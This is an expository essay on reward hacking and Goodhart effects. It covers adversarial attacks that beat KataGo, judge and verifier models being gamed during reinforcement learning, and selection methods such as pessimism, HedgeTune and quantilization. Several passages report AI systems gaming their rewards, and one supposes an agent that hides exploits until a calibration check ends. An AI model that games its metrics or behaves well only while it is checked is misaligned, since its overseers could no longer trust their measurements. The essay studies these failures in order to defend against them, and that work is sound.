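In Gao and colleagues' formula, k rounds of retraining add β·d·ln k to true quality, so each doubling of k adds about 0.69βd. Fresh labels on optimized answers reduce the β loss because they cover a region that the earlier training data missed. The α loss remains, presumably because each new reward model has ordinary errors of its own, about as large as the previous model's.

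The formula can't hold for many rounds. It implies that with k rounds, the search could go k times as far before true quality began to fall, and the peak would be k times as high, so 100 rounds would raise the peak a hundredfold. Gao and colleagues also say that it must break down beyond some number of rounds.

### Go programs that stayed beatable

The board game Go provides a demanding test of this approach. KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human, learned by playing against itself and chooses moves partly by a neural network's estimate of who is winning. In 2023 researchers trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, and it won 97% of its games. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo doesn't detect the danger. Such rings are rare when KataGo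 plays itself, so even an enormous number of those games gave it little data about them.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which was to start a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the known attack. For the second, the team ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer.

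The first defence made KataGo strong against the original attacker. In the nine rounds, each new version quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained against. The table shows how the finished defences performed against new attackers that the team trained against them. The third column gives the number of positions KataGo or the new program searched before each move. Searching 64 positions is enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

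| Defence | Games won by a new attacker | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the final round | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size or a different group of stones inside it. People defend against one variation as easily as another, but KataGo evidently learned the particular variations in its training data rather than the general idea. The attack that won 91% of games was of a different type, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Training that attack took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

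The transformer's result resembles the findings about judges. The program had a different architecture from KataGo and had never trained on KataGo's games, but it still lost 2.5% of its games against the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo. Self-play seems to have left both programs with some of the same errors.

The training made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, where the original attacker had beaten the undefended KataGo 97% of the time. But the attacker from the final round still won often at much higher levels of search, so labels on the search's results had reduced the effect but not come close to removing it.

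Ju, Wu and colleagues later alternated two kinds of network layer so that the program would take in more of the board at once, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). This cut the success rate of the ring attack from 70% to 24%. However, they measured it on positions from 24 existing games and did not train a new attacker against their program. KataGo's defences had also worked well against existing attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training language models against an attacker that keeps learning produced roughly steady gains in resistance to held-out attacks.

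Tseng and colleagues still think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, because defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, training attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

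## Telling the two effects apart and choosing a remedy

The firm's winning text had a click rate of 5.2% in the test. The cheapest way to find out how much of that was luck is to show the text to new people, and in the example the rate then fell to 4.6%. A thousand new viewers would be too few to detect such a drop, because the standard error would be 0.66 percentage points. With 5,000 viewers, it would be 0.3 points. The firm could also retest its top 50 texts on 1,000 people each, which would measure their average drop to within about 0.1 points.

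The rate can fall for reasons other than luck. If people lose interest in shoes between the two tests, every text will do worse. Retesting some randomly chosen texts at the same time guards against mistaking this for the effect of luck, since there is no reason to expect luck to lower their average.

A judge model would return the same score if run again, so the nearest equivalent to a repeat measurement is to train a second judge on a different sample of labels. If the second judge gives the winner a lower score, chance in the first judge's training data is a likely reason.

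A text that keeps its score may still be an exploit, as "Your parcel is waiting" would be. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* describes a curse that persists even with unlimited data, in which the option that looks best turns out to be worthless.

### Checking against the goal

The firm therefore needs a second measure that doesn't depend on clicks, such as purchases that customers keep. If 2% of the people who clicked on the winning text bought shoes, as with an honest ad, a million viewers would yield 920 purchases. If the text sold only as well as an honest one with a click rate of 3.1%, they would yield 620. Chance moves these figures by about 30, so the difference would be obvious. With 10,000 viewers, the firm would be comparing nine purchases with six, too few to tell the two cases apart. If purchases fall short but the click rate holds up with new viewers,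 that points to fixed error.

The second measure can't reveal errors that it shares with the first. Suppose the firm checks one judge model with another, and their errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ. If the first judge overrates the winner, the second will on average overrate it by ρ times as much, so the firm sees only 1 − ρ of the error. At the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among three leading models, more than half of the error would stay hidden.

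One protection is to add a third measure of a different kind. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained against a verifier that scores answers against a list of criteria. It compares the verifier's rewards with those from a separate panel of judges, and also tests the models on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, its rewards diverged from the panel's, and the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the two rewards stayed close and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training.

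The firm should compare the winner's shortfall with that of ordinary texts that scored nearly as high, because two measures can disagree even when a search hasn't found an exploit. In the drug-design dispute, the predictors had disagreed about ordinary molecules too.

When the exact truth is available, the comparison can be made before any search. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses written policies turned into programs, so every case has a correct verdict. The researchers generated a grid of test cases and measured how far each damaged verifier departed from the truth before training a model against it. They acknowledge that this exactness limits generality, and advertising has no program that can supply correct verdicts.

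### Varying the pressure

Once the firm has sales figures for enough texts, it can replay its selection at smaller n. The winner among 1,000 randomly chosen texts will be one of the top 50 of the full 10,000 about 99.5% of the time, so sales figures for those 50 are enough to estimate the winner's average quality at n = 1,000. For n = 100 the firm would need figures for the top 500. At n = 10,000 there is only one winner, so the firm has a single result rather than an average.

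If the errors are all small, normally distributed and unrelated to quality, quality should keep rising with n. A peak suggests exploits, heavy-tailed errors or errors that depend on quality, and retesting can help distinguish these causes. A steady rise up to n = 10,000 doesn't rule out a fall at 100,000.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem that would make this test easier to interpret, but it is stated too broadly. According to the theorem, as n grows, true quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, whatever the goal. This holds if quality turns at most once as the score rises, as in the exploit example, but not in general. Suppose a text has a quality of 1 if its score is in the generator's top 10% but not its top 1%, or if it is in the top 0.01%, and a quality of 0 otherwise. The winner's expected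 quality then rises to 0.71 at n = 25, falls to about 0.06 at n = 500 and climbs to nearly 1 by n = 100,000.

In a guided search, the number of steps replaces n. Moya and colleagues checked their model before training and after 5, 10 and 20 rounds, recording how many answers the verifier accepted and how many were correct. They call it reward hacking when the verifier accepts more answers but fewer are correct. Each check used 32 answers, so a share near one half has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and they needed to average over several runs.

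### Changing the generator

The firm can test whether guidance is causing the problem by running a blind generator and a guided one on the same metric, with the same number of scores for each. The guided winner will probably have the larger gap between score and true value simply because its score is higher, so it is fairer to compare options with the same score. If the guided ones are worse, the search has raised error more than blind selection would have.

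This may be impossible if the blind generator never reaches the guided one's scores. One run of each generator isn't enough, because five of ten identical training runs collapsed in the study that Gupta and Joshi describe. If the supplier has already trained the "blind" generator on the same judge's ratings, the comparison will understate the effect of guidance.

### What the top texts have in common

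Suppose 2% of all 10,000 texts mention a deadline. The firm would expect one such text among the top 50, and chance alone would put five or more there less than once in 250 tries. But a firm that counts 1,000 such features should expect a few to be this overrepresented by chance.

A shared feature may also be a real virtue, such as a discount. In a guided search, it may be neither a virtue nor an exploit, because the best texts may all descend from one early success and share its harmless quirks as well as whatever made it succeed.

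Editing only the feature gives a clearer answer. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a judge model that rates computer games by how they look when running. They replaced plain coloured rectangles with real artwork and left the game's code unchanged. The judge's art score rose to 1.8 times its earlier value, and randomly chosen pictures raised it as much as ones selected to fit the game. The firm could likewise add a false deadline to 100 honest texts and measure how much clicks rise.

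Part of this work can be automated. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's outputs during training, checks which words correlate with high scores and runs its own analyses. The researchers had planted biases in the reward, such as a bonus for self-praise, and gave the detector only the total score. Such a detector can still miss an exploit whose features nobody thought to measure.

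### Correcting for luck

If the gap is mostly luck, the firm can shrink its estimates. Mudd and colleagues at Meta use a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, so that the result depends less on a single assumption about how effects vary. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that correction helps most when the options are nearly tied and the samples are small, although some aggressive methods underestimate the winner in those cases. When one option is clearly ahead, the uncorrected estimate is often more accurate.

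The firm could also retest its top 100 texts on 10,000 new people each and choose again, which requires a tenth as many views as the original test. Hu and Tang's 64 audit tasks serve a similar purpose for a self-improving prompt.

Neither remedy removes exploits. Retesting can even favor them, because honest texts that reached the final by luck score lower the second time, while the parcel text stays at 4.6%.

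### Pessimism about high scores

Best-of-n returns a rare exploit almost every time one turns up. InferenceTimePessimism, the more cautious rule from Huang and colleagues, limits how much any option can gain from its score. It has a setting β, and a larger β means more caution. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw n options and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) over all n options equals β.
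3. Go through the options in turn. Reject any below the cut-off, and accept each of the others with probability (score − λ)/(highest possible score − λ).
4. Return the first accepted option, or one more random draw if the procedure accepted none.

An option that scores twice as far above the cut-off is twice as likely to be accepted. Compared with a single draw, this method multiplies an option's chance of being chosen by at most (highest possible score − λ)/β, however large n gets, whereas best-of-n can multiply it by up to n.

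In the exploit example, where one option in 10,000 scores 8 and has a quality of −2, a β of about 0.009 puts the cut-off at 2. The rule returns an exploit about 7% of the time, and expected quality settles at 2.4. Best-of-n peaks higher, at 2.8, but falls to −2 as n grows.

Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β, this rule gives the best possible worst-case guarantee. The right β depends on the metric's typical error, ε, and on how rarely the generator produces good options, and the chooser may know neither. The method also needs a number of options roughly proportional to 1/ε, while the best n for best-of-n grows only as 1/ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants, if ε = 0.001, this method needs 1,000 options, while the best n for best-of-n is 100.

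In the experiments, pessimism helped most clearly with the smallest reward model on GSM8K, where accuracy was 0.9% above that of a single draw, compared with 5.6% below for best-of-n. Across three sets of tasks and four reward models, pessimism had the higher average in eight of twelve cases, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because the team used the best β in each case and didn't tune n.

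### Tuning the pressure with true scores

HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, keeps best-of-n and looks for the right n. It requires a one-time sample of options with both a metric score and a true score. The method first converts each metric score into a rank u between 0 and 1. The winner's expected quality is the average of true quality over the density n·u^(n−1), and HedgeTune looks for the n at which its slope is zero:

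∫ quality(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive for roughly the top 1/n of options and negative for the rest. Raising n therefore moves weight into that top group, and the best n is the point at which this shift stops improving the expected result.

The same idea can tune soft best-of-n, which draws n options and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · score), where λ now sets how strongly scores count. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Khattar and colleagues found that soft selection helped their robots only modestly.

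Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a metric that ranked the top responses backwards. When only the top 5% were ranked backwards, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached around 50. They also trained small reward models on another model's preferences and found useful settings for them. When a reward model always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was not to select at all. The "true" reward in this second test came from a model, so the test can't detect errors in that model.

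The calibration sample has to contain exploits, and in the exploit example that could take about 30,000 texts with known sales. If the sample contains no exploits, quality appears to keep rising as n grows, and HedgeTune would recommend the largest n available. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also uses a small sample of true rewards, to set the weights for combining models, so its sample could miss rare exploits too.

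### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) objects that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses, including good ones. The paper's method, caution, gives each response its own penalty. A small network is trained on ordinary responses to predict the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. The network predicts these well for familiar responses and badly for unusual ones. The method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each response's score and picks the response with the highest result.

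Training the network requires prompts and sampled responses but no labels. After training, the penalty takes about as much compute as the score, and the two can run in parallel.

The table shows accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512. The team trained the network only on responses to GSM8K questions. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and most of BIG-Bench Hard is not maths.

| Choose by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
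|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5% | 11.5 → 8.5% | 17.3 → 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 → 80.3% | 13.6 → 11.9% | 22.9 → 22.1% |
| Both (caution) | 82.6 → 81.1% | 12.3 → 10.1% | 18.5 → 11.0% |

On GSM8K the combination worked best. On the other two datasets the reward model only made results worse, and picking the most familiar response was better. Some of the benefit may come from demoting answers in the wrong format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th, probably because it ignored the required format.

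The network shouldn't predict the activations too accurately. Larger networks were more accurate but led to worse selections, because they also predicted the activations of strange responses well. The penalty doesn't measure whether a response is right, so it wouldn't penalise an exploit written in an ordinary style. A guided search with access to the penalised score can also optimise that score.

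### Choosing at random from the top

Quantilization means picking a random option from a fixed top fraction, which prevents the decline seen with best-of-n. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for AI systems. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her guarantee that if a system picks at random from the top 10% of some trusted distribution of actions, its expected harm is at most 10 times that of acting on the distribution itself. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. These limits hold because no action becomes more than 10 or 100 times as likely. If one text in 10,000 is an exploit, picking from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 100 chance of returning an exploit.

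The guarantee offers little protection if exploits are already common, and it weakens with repetition. If the firm retrains its generator three times, each time on the top 10% of the previous version's texts, the factor can reach 1,000. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also needs a limit on how far the metric can underrate an action. Otherwise, either plain imitation of the trusted behaviour or full optimization offers a better guarantee. Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks where ordinary optimizers gamed the reward. In a pinball game, for example, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. Quantilizers that imitated the best human demonstrations beat the optimizers in all three tasks. Compared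 with imitating all the demonstrations, they did much better on one task, though only at the strictest setting, and somewhat worse on the other two.

For reinforcement learning, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a penalty on how far a trained system strays from a trusted one, measured by how often it reaches each situation and what it does there. In a traffic simulation, a system that gamed its reward left cars standing on motorway slip roads, which human drivers rarely do. The penalty discourages such behaviour even if nobody anticipated it, but it also discourages good behaviour that is new.

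### A stricter check

Fixing the metric may help more than searching harder. Zhou and colleagues had a language model write 8 or 32 programs for each of many practice problems, filtered the programs with unit tests, and retrained the model on those the filter kept. A strict filter kept only programs that passed every test, while a partial filter kept those that passed at least half of the tests but not all.

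The retrained model solved 1.8 percentage points more of the new problems with the strict filter and 8 programs per problem than with the partial filter and 32. Going from 8 programs to 32 added 1.6 points under the strict filter and had no detectable effect under the partial one. But the partial filter was unusually bad because it excluded every program that passed all the tests. In a related comparison, letting those programs through cut the strict filter's lead from 3.0 points to 1.0. Another limitation is that the study measured the retrained model, not the selected programs.

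Hiding three quarters of the correct programs from the filter's output made no measurable difference as long as enough remained, but making a quarter of the admitted programs wrong lowered performance by 1.6 points. A filter that rejects many good programs can therefore still work well here, though not in reinforcement learning, where rejecting a right answer trains the model away from it. The firm might use a stricter check that rejects any text that doesn't say it is selling shoes. This would remove the parcel text, along with some clever ads.

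### Hidden metrics

Keeping the metric secret may stop an agency from gaming it, but it won't stop a hill climber from finding exploits or a blind generator from writing them by chance. Zhou and colleagues' model never saw the unit tests, but it trained on programs selected using those tests, so it still received some information about them.

A better use of secrecy is to keep a second measure out of the search and apply it only to finalists. Each time the firm rejects a finalist on this measure and resumes the search, it reveals some information about the measure. If the measure is a hidden test set and the firm reveals only "pass" or "fail", ten answers can lead the search to at most 1,024 different outcomes. Luck with the hidden items can then inflate the final score by at most 3.7 standard deviations on average, which is the limit for the best of 1,024 candidates chosen without knowledge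 of the items. This limit covers only luck with the items, so the search may still find a fixed error in the hidden measure.

### Searching fewer options

Some AI safety researchers argue against building systems that search for whichever plan a grader rates highest. They argue that such a system will look for the grader's mistakes, and that no grader can judge every possible plan reliably. They would have the system consider a few plans and avoid lines of thought likely to produce misleading ones, as people usually do.

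Critics reply that choosing among a few plans is still selection, and that people who consider only a few plans still fall for scams and bad ideologies. A system that searches less may also lose out to one that searches more. The proposal is easier to apply to ads. If the firm lets its generator combine only approved statements about the shoes, neither a blind sampler nor a guided search can produce "Your parcel is waiting". The firm gives up any good ad that needs a new statement, and the generator can still combine true statements in misleading ways.

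### When the generator already knows the metric

InferenceTimePessimism, HedgeTune and quantilization all rely on the generator's ordinary output. They work best if exploits are rare in that output, but a guided search can make exploits common. HedgeTune's recommended n also becomes outdated when the generator changes, as n = 600 did once exploits became 25 times as common.

The agency poses a worse problem. If half of the texts it sends are exploits that score 8, picking at random from the top 1% returns an exploit every time. The firm could detect this from true sales figures for those texts, and calibrating HedgeTune on them would then lead it to select less strongly. But an agency that expects a calibration can send texts without exploits until the calibration is over.

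The firm can counter a guided search by labeling the winners and retraining its judge, or by keeping the generator close to a trusted one. Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. With the agency, the firm can also change the incentive by paying for purchases that customers keep instead of for clicks.
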